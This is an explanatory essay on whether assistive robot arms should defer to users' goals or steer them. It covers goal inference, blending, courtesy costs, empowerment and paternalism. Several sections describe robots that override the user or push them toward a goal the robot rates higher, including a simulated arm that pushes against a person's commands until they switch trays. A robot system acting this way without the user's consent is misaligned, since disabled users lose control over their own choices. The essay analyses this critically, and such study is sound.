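# Should assistive robots avoid influencing human goals or steer people toward better ones?

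## What it means for a robot to influence a person's goal

Assistive robots help people with physical tasks they find hard or impossible to do alone, such as lifting a cup or opening a door. The robot usually has to work out what the person wants before it can help, and its software may also calculate that a different choice would turn out better. Whether the robot should then try to change the person's goal is partly an engineering question and partly an ethical one.

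Suppose a person is using a joystick and a robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. The person steers the arm toward the left bottle, but the robot rates the right bottle as the better one to pick up first. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment on this case in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. They suggest that the left bottle may be too heavy, or that the robot may be more certain of where the right one is. If the left bottle is too heavy for the arm, the person's plan will fail however well the robot can see. If the robot has only located the right bottle more precisely, the plan is poor because of the robot's own sensors, and better sensors would make it a good one.

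### Who uses assistive arms

More than one million American adults have physical disabilities that make it hard to take a bite of food or pour a glass of water, according to *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021). Some have tetraplegia, the partial or complete loss of movement and feeling in all four limbs and the trunk. *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* reports that people with tetraplegia rank the use of their arms and hands as most important, often above walking.

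People who need a robot arm would mostly use it for everyday tasks. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 14 people in Germany with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, who had used a wheelchair-mounted arm for at least three months. Ten used it every day. Eleven used it to handle objects, eleven to serve themselves drinks, and ten for things like scratching or putting on glasses. All 14 found it useful, but 32 patients in the study had received an arm, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

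Such users are still rare. In *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues (2026) count three arms that have reached the market and note that researchers have tested most other devices in controlled settings, on participants without disabilities. This limits what many experiments can show about goals, because a participant who could reach out and take the bottle has less at stake in what the arm does. After four studies with non-disabled participants, Losey and colleagues also tried their system with two disabled adults who use assistive devices to eat every day.

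The robot does some of its own planning because these arms are hard to steer. An arm may have seven joints while the joystick has two axes, and some users have only a breath-operated sip-and-puff device or a brain-computer interface. The usual remedy is to divide the controls into modes. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a user who wants to cut and spear a piece of tofu positions the fork in one mode, tilts it in another, lowers it in a third, switches back to straighten it, and then changes mode again to stab.

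Shared autonomy is control in which a person's commands and a robot's own planning jointly determine what the robot does. Some published definitions add a purpose, but the purpose varies. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) defines it as combining the two to achieve the user's *intended goals*, while Nikolaidis and colleagues define it as combining them to help the user *complete a task*. A robot that persuades a user who wants the left bottle to choose another may be doing shared autonomy well under the second definition, but it is not doing shared autonomy under the first.

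### How a robot infers a goal

The person in the example has not told the robot which bottle they want. The robot has to infer it from the joystick, and the standard method rests on a simple model of people: they are more likely to take actions that serve their goal than actions that do not. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, make this exact by giving every sequence of inputs a cost for each possible goal. The probability that a person with goal g produces a given sequence falls exponentially as its cost rises:

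P(inputs | g) ∝ exp(−cost of the inputs for g)

Bayes' rule then turns this around, from how likely the inputs are given a goal to how likely the goal is given the inputs:

P(g | inputs) = P(inputs | g) · P(g) / Σ P(inputs | g′) · P(g′)

where the sum runs over all the goals on the robot's list. The resulting probability distribution is the robot's belief.

This example uses invented numbers to show one update. Suppose a person can only push left or push right, and that for someone who wants the left bottle, a push right is 1.4 units worse than a push left. Since exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, that person is a quarter as likely to push right as left, which gives probabilities of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. For someone who wants the right bottle, the probabilities are reversed. The robot starts with no idea which bottle the person wants, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. The person then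 pushes left.

- Left bottle: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- Right bottle: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Dividing 0.40 and 0.10 by their sum, 0.50, gives the robot a belief of 0.8 for the left bottle and 0.2 for the right. A second push left would raise the belief for the left bottle to about 0.94. If the person's hand slipped and the second push went right instead, the belief would return to 0.5 for each bottle, so the slip alone would not make the robot favor the wrong one.

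A robot with a belief of 0.94 that the person wants the left bottle can still rate the right one higher, because the belief doesn't measure which bottle is better. Deference (helping with the goal the person has) and steering (acting to move them to a goal the robot rates higher) call for different behaviour only when the robot rates another bottle above the one the person wants.

The inference can also go wrong because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals on the list. If the person is reaching for a glass behind two bottles, and only the bottles are on the list, the robot will come to assign a high probability to one of them. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose new goals as the scene changes. For example, "put food in the oven" may join the list once the oven is open. Their robot returns full control to the person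 when the joystick input matches none of the goals.

Javdani and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Suppose the arm drifts right under its own power and the software counts that drift as evidence of what the person wants. The software then assigns a higher probability to the bottle on the right and helps more in that direction, which raises the probability again. They break the loop by computing the probability from the person's inputs alone. But they also assume that the person's goal is fixed and that the person acts without considering the robot's assistance. A real person may watch the arm drift right, change their mind, and start pushing right too. The software's estimate then correctly tracks the new goal but doesn't record that the robot's movement caused it.

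### Blending two commands

Once the robot has a belief it needs a rule for combining its own command with the person's. The commonest is a weighted average:

u = a·u_R + (1 − a)·u_H

Here u_H is the person's command, u_R is the robot's, u is what the arm does, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the person controls the arm directly (teleoperation), and at a = 1 the robot is fully autonomous and the joystick has no effect. For example, if −1 is full speed left and +1 is full speed right, the person might command −1 while the robot commands +1. The arm then moves left at 0.4 of full speed when a = 0.3, stands still when a = 0.5, and moves right, against the joystick, when a = 0.7.

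Many systems give the robot a larger share of control as its estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) let 24 participants set the robot's share with a dial in one part of the study. In another part, the experimenters set it without telling participants the value. There, higher values improved performance at grasping objects but lowered participants' sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are changing things. The robot and the participant were trying to grasp the same object, so people can feel a loss of control even when the robot shares their goal.

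The formula leaves open which goal u_R serves. Losey and colleagues have the robot move toward each possible goal in proportion to its belief that the person wants that goal. If the bottles stand at −1 and +1, the arm is at 0, and the robot's belief is 0.8 for the left bottle and 0.2 for the right, its command is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6, which helps the person move left. The command does not depend on which bottle would be better for the person. A designer who wanted the robot to steer could keep the same formula and point u_R at the bottle on the right instead.

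A blending system usually starts helping only once it can confidently predict the person's goal, which can take a while. In a feeding task that Javdani and colleagues studied, such a system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31% of the time. Their own method picks the action with the best expected outcome across all the goals that remain possible. With two bottles ahead, it can move the arm forward immediately and choose left or right once the person's inputs are clearer.

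### Actions, means and ends

At a = 1, the arm may go to the bottle on the right while the person still wants the one on the left. This overrides the person without changing their goal. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that a robot that maximised only task performance would do this, because only the robot's actions move anything in their set-up. Influence, by contrast, works through the person and can affect different parts of what they are doing.

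A robot can influence a person's *action* without changing their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that lead a person into situations where their next move reveals their goal. For example, a robot arm might stop halfway between two bottles, so that the person has to push it clearly toward one of them. This changes how the person pushes, but they still want the same bottle.

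A *means* is a goal chosen to serve a further end, and it can be mistaken by the person's own standards. For example, a person who wants to clear the table without spilling anything might pick the left bottle because it is nearer. If the robot arm's hesitation leads them to notice that the bottle is too heavy, and they switch, the robot has changed a means. Nikolaidis and colleagues give similar cases, in which a user chooses an unstable grasp or stacks something heavy on something fragile.

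An *end* is something a person wants for its own sake. The person might care about clearing the table in their own order and at their own pace because it is one of the few household jobs they still do. If a robot keeps pressing the faster choice until they care only about speed, it has changed an end, though from outside this might look like the same favour as before.

A robot that lists a person's goals as "left bottle, right bottle" has no record of why the person wants either, so it can't easily tell whether it is influencing a means or an end. The same intervention can affect a means for one person and an end for another. *Relational Appliances* (2026) describes a robot that sits inside a refrigerator and recommends snacks with the user's health in mind. Its recommendations might help someone who is already trying to eat better do so, but for someone who wants chocolate and has no such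 ambition, they would be advice about what to want.

### Two definitions of influence

People also change their goals on their own. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) presents an algorithm for robots whose partners switch goals partway through a task. The robot detects the switch, updates its belief about the person's goal, and helps with the new one. In an example from *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a person about to hand something to a robot heads for one spot, sees the robot moving toward another, and changes course to meet it. A robot that only tracks goals may be unable to tell these two kinds of change apart. The difference depends on what the person would have done if the robot had acted differently or been absent, which nobody can observe directly.

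Influence can be defined as any departure from what the person would otherwise have done. Researchers have measured it by checking whether a person's behaviour changes when they remove the robot, or by how far the behaviour strays from some nominal pattern. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too loose because not every departure is meaningful. They call a robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) influential only if the person follows a different policy in response *and* the robot's expected total reward is higher than under its original policy.

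The definitions differ on whether accidental effects count as influence. If a faulty camera makes the arm lurch to the right, the person might give up on the left bottle and take the right one, with no gain to the robot's reward. The robot has then influenced the person under the broad definition but not under Sagheb and colleagues' definition. The narrower definition is useful to an engineer who wants to design influence, since it picks out changes that an optimiser would seek. It is less useful for understanding what has happened to the person, who has lost the left bottle either way. A rise in the robot's reward also doesn't show that the person is better off. In one of Sagheb and colleagues' driving experiments, an autonomous car earned more reward the slower the human driver went.

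The broad comparison is the better starting point for the ethical question, once it is narrowed from behaviour to goals. Goal influence is any difference between the goal a person pursues with the robot present and the goal they would have pursued without it. This includes the lurching arm but excludes the arm that only made someone push the joystick harder. The influence need not be bad, so telling a person that the left bottle is cracked would count. Sagheb and colleagues use "manipulating" human behaviour to mean any influence that raises the reward, whereas ethicists reserve the word for influence that bypasses a person's judgment, and disagree about exactly what that requires.

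### Autonomy, paternalism and nudges

The word "autonomy" in "shared autonomy" refers to a machine's capacity to act without commands, but philosophers use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. A robot arm can threaten autonomy in this sense, but it can also support it, for example by letting someone pour their own drink again. Christman, in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions the view that technology and the built environment are among the things that make autonomous living possible.

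Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds that the interference goes against the person's will. An arm that takes the right-hand bottle regardless of what the person wants fits this description better than one that leans right until the person changes their mind. Weak paternalism corrects only someone's means, or a choice they made without knowing the facts, while strong paternalism replaces their ends. Stopping a person from lifting a bottle they do not know is too heavy would be weak paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes a related "soft" doctrine, under which paternalism can be justified only if the person's choice of action was not substantially voluntary. A robot that steers people for its manufacturer's convenience is not paternalistic, because it is not acting for their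 good.

A nudge predictably alters people's choices by changing how options appear, without removing any option or making it much more costly. A robot arm would nudge a person by coming to rest slightly nearer the right bottle. The refrigerator robot's suggestions are close to nudges. In interviews after using it, participants stressed that the final choice had remained theirs, and some were glad not to have to think about it. But the interviews only record how the advice felt, and a person can feel entirely free while choosing something they would not have chosen without it.

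### Three views and four disputes

One view is that the robot should leave the person's goal alone. If they want the left bottle, it helps them with that bottle, and its objective might penalize any action likely to change their mind. Another view is that the robot should steer, because going along with a plan it can tell is failing does little to help the person. A third is that it should steer only under stated conditions, such as when the person seems willing to switch or has not yet settled on a bottle. The views differ on how much deference reduces efficiency, how much steering reduces trust, and whether a robot can help at all without influencing the goal. They also differ on when steering becomes manipulation and whether the person or the robot is the better judge of which bottle should go first.

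## The case for leaving the person's goal alone

The argument for deference depends on why people's choices matter. If they matter because people usually know what is good for them, a robot that rated bottles more accurately than its user would have some claim to choose for them. John Stuart Mill gave a different reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that if people have ordinary common sense and experience, their own way of arranging their lives is best because it is their own, not because it is best in itself. If Mill is right, a person who clears the left-hand bottle first, a little inefficiently, would lose something if a robot steered them to the right-hand one.

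Mill's reason applies even when the robot is right. A user could accept that the right bottle is the better choice and still object to a machine that keeps influencing them until they choose it. The argument is stronger for ends, such as clearing the table in one's own order, than for means. If the left bottle is too heavy for the arm, helping the person try to lift it will not get them a clear table. A deferential helper can still mention the weight, and then help with the left bottle anyway if the person wants to try.

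### The arm as a hand

A disabled user relies on an assistive arm to do what other people do with their hands. Someone who can reach the left bottle can pick it up even if others rate the right one higher. If the arm steers toward the right bottle, its user has to work against it to get the left one. Only people who need the arm bear that burden, however good the robot's suggestions are.

Disability-rights writers have long argued that human helpers should leave a person's goals alone. Adolf Ratzka, a founder of the independent living movement in Sweden, said that independence means having the same choices and control in everyday life that non-disabled people take for granted, rather than doing everything by oneself. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) similarly calls for people to have mobility in the manner and at the time of their choice.

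Because an assistive arm has a planner, it is less like a hand than like a personal assistant whom a disabled person hires and directs. An assistant can see that a plan is poor, and may say so, but the employer decides. If the assistant helped more readily with some goals than with others, the employer would have to bargain for help, and the assistant would have become a supervisor. The employer could at least hire someone else, but a person who cannot lift a bottle without the arm can only resist its steering or go without. Because many users rely on their arm every day, even a slight bias toward some goals could affect most of the times they drink, eat or open a door.

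A supervisor may also be too cautious. In 1972, Robert Perske argued that overprotecting people with intellectual disabilities denies them the "dignity of risk", the ordinary chance of failing that comes with running one's own life. Someone who insists on the heavy bottle and spills it has taken the same risk as anyone clearing their own table.

Collier and colleagues measured a loss of agency, which gives this argument some support. But *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* notes that users value different levels of autonomy in different situations, while most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level. Javdani and colleagues cite work in which people often preferred more control, but also an experiment in which people willingly let a robot assign tasks when this made the team run more smoothly. Letting a robot decide is consistent with deference if the person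 chooses to hand over the decision, but not if the robot takes it without being asked.

### Helping with every goal at once

A robot that defers needs an objective in which its own ranking of the bottles plays no part. Hindsight optimisation, the method of Javdani and colleagues, has this property. For each possible goal g, the software calculates Q_g, the cost of taking an action now and then finishing as cheaply as possible. It picks the action with the lowest average cost, weighted by the robot's belief:

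a* = argmin over a of Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here x is the state of the arm and its surroundings, u is the person's input, and b(g) is the probability that the person wants g. Javdani and colleagues give the robot the same cost function they attribute to the person, which is based on the distance left to travel. The robot therefore gives a bottle more weight only if the person is more likely to want it.

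Some invented costs show how this works. Suppose one bottle stands ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. Moving left costs 4 if the person wants the left bottle and 8 if they want the right one. Moving right costs the reverse, and moving straight ahead costs 5 in either case. With a belief of 0.6 for the left bottle, the expected costs are:

- Left: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6
- Right: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4
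- Straight ahead: 5

The arm moves straight ahead until the probability it assigns to the left bottle passes 0.75. Moving left is then the better option under the robot's objective function, so the arm turns. The designer does not have to choose that threshold, because it follows from the objective function.

An exact solution would also plan for how the robot's belief about the goal will change as the person keeps steering. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Solving one exactly is generally infeasible when movements are continuous. Hindsight optimisation simplifies the problem by evaluating each movement as if the robot will learn the goal at the next moment. The resulting estimate is either accurate or too optimistic, because learning the goal sooner never makes the task harder. This simplification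 lets the software update the arm's movement 50 times a second.

The shortcut also means that the robot never acts just to find out what the person wants, because it plans as if it will soon learn this anyway. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared control, since the person's constant steering provides that information, and earlier research suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. Their robot also reduces its help as it nears a likely target, so that the user can adjust the final grip. In their user studies, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input using this robot than using a system that predicts a goal before helping.

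But the method treats the person's goal as fixed, so it doesn't account for the robot's influence on it. In the example, the arm turns left while there is still nearly a one in four chance that the person wants the bottle on the right. If they do want that bottle but settle for the one on the left, the formula counts the result as a success.

### Penalising a change of goal

To avoid influencing a goal, a robot has to predict how the person will respond to it. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, built a model that does this for a person and a robot who move separately and choose from the same set of objects. If the robot heads for one object, the person may give it up and go for another. The model therefore separates the goal the person had before considering the robot's choice from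 the goal they have afterwards:

P(goal after | robot's choice) = Σ P(goal after | goal before, robot's choice) · P(goal before)

The sum runs over every goal the person might have had before. P(goal before) is the robot's ordinary belief about that goal, inferred from the person's movements. For the other term, Pandya and colleagues use a formula in which people tend to choose objects that are close to them, far from the robot's target, and near the object they already had in mind.

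A courtesy cost can then penalise robot choices that change the person's goal. Pandya and colleagues first tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL cost = Σ P(after) · ln [P(after) / P(before)]

It is zero when the robot's choice leaves the belief exactly as it was. They then replaced it with a cost that looks only at the leading goal, the one the person most probably had before:

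leading-goal cost = −P(the person still has the leading goal afterwards)

The two costs can favour opposite choices, though both sound like ways to leave a goal alone. In this invented example, the robot has two options, and the possible goals are a left, a middle and a right bottle.

| | Left | Middle | Right | KL cost | Leading-goal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
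| After option 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.024 | −0.5 |
| After option 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.137 | −0.7 |

For option 1, the KL cost is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.024. The same calculation gives about 0.137 for option 2. A robot that minimises the KL cost therefore picks option 1, while one that minimises the leading-goal cost picks option 2.

Option 2 raises the probability of the left bottle from 0.6 to 0.7, so at least 0.1 must have come from cases where the person wanted the middle or right bottle. The leading-goal cost rewards the robot for changing the person's goal in those cases. Even if a third option left the belief at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the robot would still pick option 2, since −0.7 is lower than −0.6. A cost meant to protect the person's goal can thus lead the robot to influence it, by entrenching whatever the robot already thinks the goal is.

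Pandya and colleagues had a practical reason to drop the KL cost. In simulation, it made the robot's goal switch back and forth, and the simulated person's goal switched with it. They explain that the robot kept changing its own goal to stop its belief about the person from changing. But that belief should change as the person moves, even if they are walking toward the object they wanted all along. If the robot changes course in response, the person may react, which changes the belief again. The leading-goal cost ignores small shifts among the less likely goals, and both goals settled when they used it. Pandya and colleagues illustrate the difference with example runs rather than a count of how often each cost caused the switching.

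The KL cost can also miss influence altogether. Suppose the belief is 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right, and the robot's choice would make anyone who wanted the left bottle take the right one, and the other way round. The belief afterwards is still 0.5 and 0.5, so the KL cost is zero even though every possible person has switched. A designer could avoid both problems by penalising the probability of a switch directly:

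switching cost = Σ P(goal before) · [1 − P(same goal after | goal before, robot's choice)]

Pandya and colleagues' model already contains both terms, though they do not test this cost. It would still be only as good as the model's estimate of how people react.

In simulation, the person abandoned their initial goal in 61% of runs with a robot that went to its nearest object, 42% with a robot that inferred the person's goal and chose a different one, and 18% with the paper's own controller, which uses the leading-goal cost except when the person seems undecided. So a robot that tries to keep out of someone's way can still disturb their plans quite often. But the simulated people followed simple rules, and participants in the user study reported changing their goals less around the robot that only avoided their inferred goal than around the new controller.

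### Keeping options open

Another way to defer is to help without guessing the goal. A robot could clear a blocked hallway so that the person can walk wherever they like, or it could pick the person up and carry them to where it thinks they are going. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use this contrast to introduce assistance through empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

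E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of the person's actions, and S_T is the state after T steps. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reveals about the outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a robot that makes four more reachable raises this to 3 bits.

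The empowerment measure counts only differences that the person can use. Du and colleagues imagine a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two of the others lead to the same place. Opening all four adds nothing over opening one door to each of the two places the person can reach. The robot's total reward combines its ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, with a weighted term for the person's empowerment.

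They compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid where the robot could move heavy blocks that trapped a person. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
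| Inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Inference, every space a candidate goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

The failures happened when the robot put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, and neither made further progress. Empowerment avoided this but was slower than inference from a short, correct list of goals. It took about 20% more steps in the corner and nearly twice as many in the centre.

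Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, neither of which could see the landing site. One copilot had an extra reward for empowerment. Empowerment takes too long to calculate exactly during a game, so they roughly estimated it from how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random simulated continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other.

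The effect on people's sense of control is less clear. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the goal, so the study tested empowerment only as an addition to a task reward.

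A robot can keep a person's options open without respecting their choice. In the grid, the centre has the highest empowerment and a corner has the lowest, but a person may want to be in the corner. Putting the last bottle away and closing the cupboard also leaves fewer states within easy reach, but it may be what the person is trying to do. A robot that weighted empowerment too heavily could work against anyone who wanted to finish something.

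The number of options can also be misleading. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on, whose only choices are things like whether to eat now or later. Raz argues that the man is not autonomous, because none of his choices matter much. A robot could raise the man's empowerment by giving him more choices of this kind, such as where to put his plate. It would need some idea of what people care about to know that he would rather have a ladder, but the empowerment measure was meant to work without that knowledge.

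### Finding a goal that can change

Most forms of deference require an estimate of the person's goal, and that estimate can go out of date. A robot that keeps helping with a smoothie after the person has decided on a parfait is no longer deferring to them. The robot can watch for signs that the goal has changed, but many goals begin with the same actions, so the signs may come late.

*I've Changed My Mind* describes a cooking robot that looks for combinations of the person's past actions that still fit a single recipe. If none of the combinations it is tracking fit, it infers that the person has switched recipes. It then searches for earlier actions that could also belong to the new recipe, prioritizing those common to many recipes, such as fetching fruit. To identify the new goal sooner, the robot does these common jobs itself. The person and the robot take turns and cannot repeat an action,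 so this leaves the person with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

The researchers tested the robot in simulation on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. After the goal changed, the robot identified the new one sooner than a method that passively updated its belief. They also ran one demonstration on a real robot, with a researcher as the human partner. The researcher started a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the switch quickly, while the passive method had trouble detecting it until the final step.

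*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* applies a similar idea to goals that stay fixed. It defines a critical decision point as a state where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot measures this by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i is the distribution of actions expected from someone with goal i, and D measures the difference between two distributions. For example, salad and stew share many ingredients, so the robot can finish gathering those without putting anything in the bowl or the pan, and then see where the person puts the kale.

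In simulation, this approach added an average of 0.70 unnecessary steps to recipes that took about 18.7 steps. Three comparison methods added between 7.02 and 11.0. In two demonstrations, the robot worked with a researcher as its partner. It took one extra step while making a kale and tomato smoothie, and three while making a nut and chocolate parfait, where it wrongly fetched berries.

These robots are meant to change what a person does next, not what they want, so in principle they can defer to the person's goal. But a person who has not decided between salad and stew may feel pushed to decide when only the kale is left, or might choose stew because the pan is nearer. The experiments could not detect either effect. In the simulations, software assigned the simulated people's goals and any switches happened at random, so the robot could not influence them. In the real-robot test of goal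 changes, the researcher switched goals at the same planned moment with each method.

Changing the controls is a less intrusive way to get a revealing action. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, do this for robotic arms that users operate one mode at a time. If two bottles stand side by side, moving the arm left or right reveals much more about which one the person wants than moving it up or down. Their software predicts how the robot's estimate of the person's goal would change in each mode and selects the mode that would best distinguish the possible goals. In a pilot study with eight people, this reduced the number of button presses. Participants requested the help themselves, mostly near the start of a task, so they knew when the software was choosing a mode for them.

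The robot can also wait. The one Fu and colleagues built hands control back to the person when no goal on its list fits. When its language model proposes new goals, it accounts for the ones the person has already completed or rejected. In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time they spent controlling the arm themselves and increased their satisfaction compared with existing methods. The drawback of waiting is that the person gets no help when the robot is least able to tell what they want.

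*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the robot reveal its guess about the user's goal. If it infers that the user wants a tissue, it moves clearly toward the tissue, so the user can stop steering if the guess is right or correct it early if it is wrong. This leaves the user to judge whether the robot has understood them. But moving clearly toward the tissue also makes the tissue easier to take, and a user who wanted the cup beside it might decide that correcting the arm is not worth the effort.

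## The case for steering people toward better goals

When an arm moves toward the tissue and its user gives up on the cup, the robot has changed the user's goal without its designer intending it. Supporters of steering think a robot should sometimes change a goal on purpose. People choose grasps that will slip, trays that are already full, and objects that put their hand in the way of a moving arm. Someone in a wheelchair may not be able to see into the tray or feel how heavy the bottle is, while the robot may have a camera above the table and force sensors in its wrist. If the robot helps them lift a bottle that will slip, it only makes the spill happen sooner, and supporters of steering would call that poor help even if it looks respectful.

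A deferential robot could still tell the person about a problem, and if it can do so in time, there is much less reason to steer by movement. But an arm may have no way to speak, and a warning can come too late if the person's hand is already moving. In an example from *I've Changed My Mind*, heavy machinery and hearing protection prevent a mason from telling a robot that the plan has changed. The same noise would drown out a robot's advice.

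### Mistakes, dangers and character

Steering is easiest to defend when it corrects a poor way of pursuing a goal the person already has, which is known as weak paternalism. For example, someone who wants to put something down might head for a full tray. Steering them to an empty one is justified only if the robot is right about the trays and the person has no other reason for their choice, such as a plan to push the other things aside.

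Protecting someone's health or safety needs more defence than correcting a means, because although nearly everyone wants to avoid injury, people also accept risks for the sake of things they care about. A person may know that the pan is hot and still want to do the cooking. The robot would then need a rule for weighing the risk against the cooking, which its sensors cannot provide. Overriding a person's choice to take a risk they understand and accept is strong paternalism. In *Robotic Nudges*, an essay on companion robots that influence their users, Borenstein and Arkin give the example of a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. They think such measures need a stronger argument because they intrude further on autonomy. Steering a user away from swinging the pan toward a child is not paternalistic, because it is done to protect the child.

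Improving a person's ultimate goals or character is even harder to justify. If a robot steers its user toward generosity, the designer can't defend this by pointing to what the user already wants, unless the user wants to be generous. The designer has to show that generosity is better by a standard the user may not share, and that a machine in the user's home should promote it.

### Planning over a goal that can change

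Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, worked out how a robot could steer someone who is mistaken. Hindsight optimisation treats the person's goal as hidden but fixed. Tian and colleagues make it part of the state, alongside things like the position of the arm, so that the robot can plan to change it:

s = (x, θ)

Here x is the physical state and θ is the person's "internal model." Depending on the task, θ can stand for the person's goal, their preferences about how the arm should move, or their understanding of how the arm responds to the controls.

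The robot then needs two rules about the person. One, written P(u_H | x, θ), gives the probability of each command they might send with their current θ. It takes the same form as the rule that Javdani and colleagues use to infer goals. The other rule describes how experience changes θ:

θ_(t+1) = f(θ_0, x_(0:t+1), u_(0:t))

The person's next θ depends on the one they started with and on all the states and commands since then. Tian and colleagues train a neural network to represent f, rather than taking it from a psychological theory. The training data are recordings of real or simulated people who are still learning a task. Nobody can observe θ directly, so they search for the f that makes the recorded commands most probable. This would normally take far too much computation, because the person's best commands change every time θ does. Tian and colleagues reduce the computation by treating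 the arm's motion as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's likely commands.

With both rules, the robot can compare its options by predicting how the person will respond to each one, how that experience will change θ, and what the person will do next.

### The three trays

In one of their simulations, a person steers an arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one has enough room. The robot's sensors have detected which one. The arm executes an equal blend of the two commands (a = 0.5), and the robot's reward, leaving out the weights, is:

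r = −(distance to the empty tray)² − (size of the executed command)² − (departure from the person's command)²

The robot tries to change the person's mind even though its reward includes only the task, the effort of moving and a penalty for intervening.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the person is steering toward a full tray and the task lasts ten seconds. If the robot goes along, it incurs a penalty of 3 each second because the object gets no closer to the empty tray. If it pushes toward the empty tray, the two commands cancel out and the arm stands still. The penalty is then 5 each second, which is the same 3 plus 2 for departing from the person's command. A robot that treats the goal as fixed compares totals of 30 and 50 and goes along. But if the robot's model predicts that the person will switch trays after three seconds of pushing, the total for pushing is only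 15, ignoring the small penalty for moving once both are heading for the empty tray. The robot therefore pushes, as it would for any predicted switch in under six seconds.

The simulated robot behaved much like this. It put in more effort early and less later, and it completed the task with a higher total reward than a robot that treated the person's goal as fixed. The second robot pushed too weakly to change the goal and eventually carried out the person's commands. Both robots had the same reward function, so the steering came from the first robot's model of how people change their minds. A designer could therefore build a robot that steers people without deciding that it should steer them.

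Tian and colleagues also simulated a person who wants to move the arm straight to a cup, although grasps made this way tend to fail. The robot steered the person toward approaching from above. In both simulations, the researchers assumed that "the robot knows best", so they did not test what happens when the sensors are wrong.

### What changed the simulated person's mind

In the tray example, the person has overlooked a fact. One might expect the robot to change their mind by getting them to notice it, but the simulation does not work that way. One of the simulated people updates their goal by Bayes' rule:

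new belief in θ ∝ P(u | x, θ) · old belief in θ

Here u is the command the arm executed, including the robot's contribution. The simulated person treats the arm's movement as evidence about which tray to want. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.2 for the empty tray and 0.4 for each of the two full ones, and the arm moves toward the empty tray. Suppose also that this movement has a probability of 0.8 if the person wants the empty tray and 0.2 if they want either full one. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching movement probability gives 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. Dividing 0.16 by the sum of the three gives 0.5, so one movement raises the probability of the empty tray from 0.2 to 0.5.

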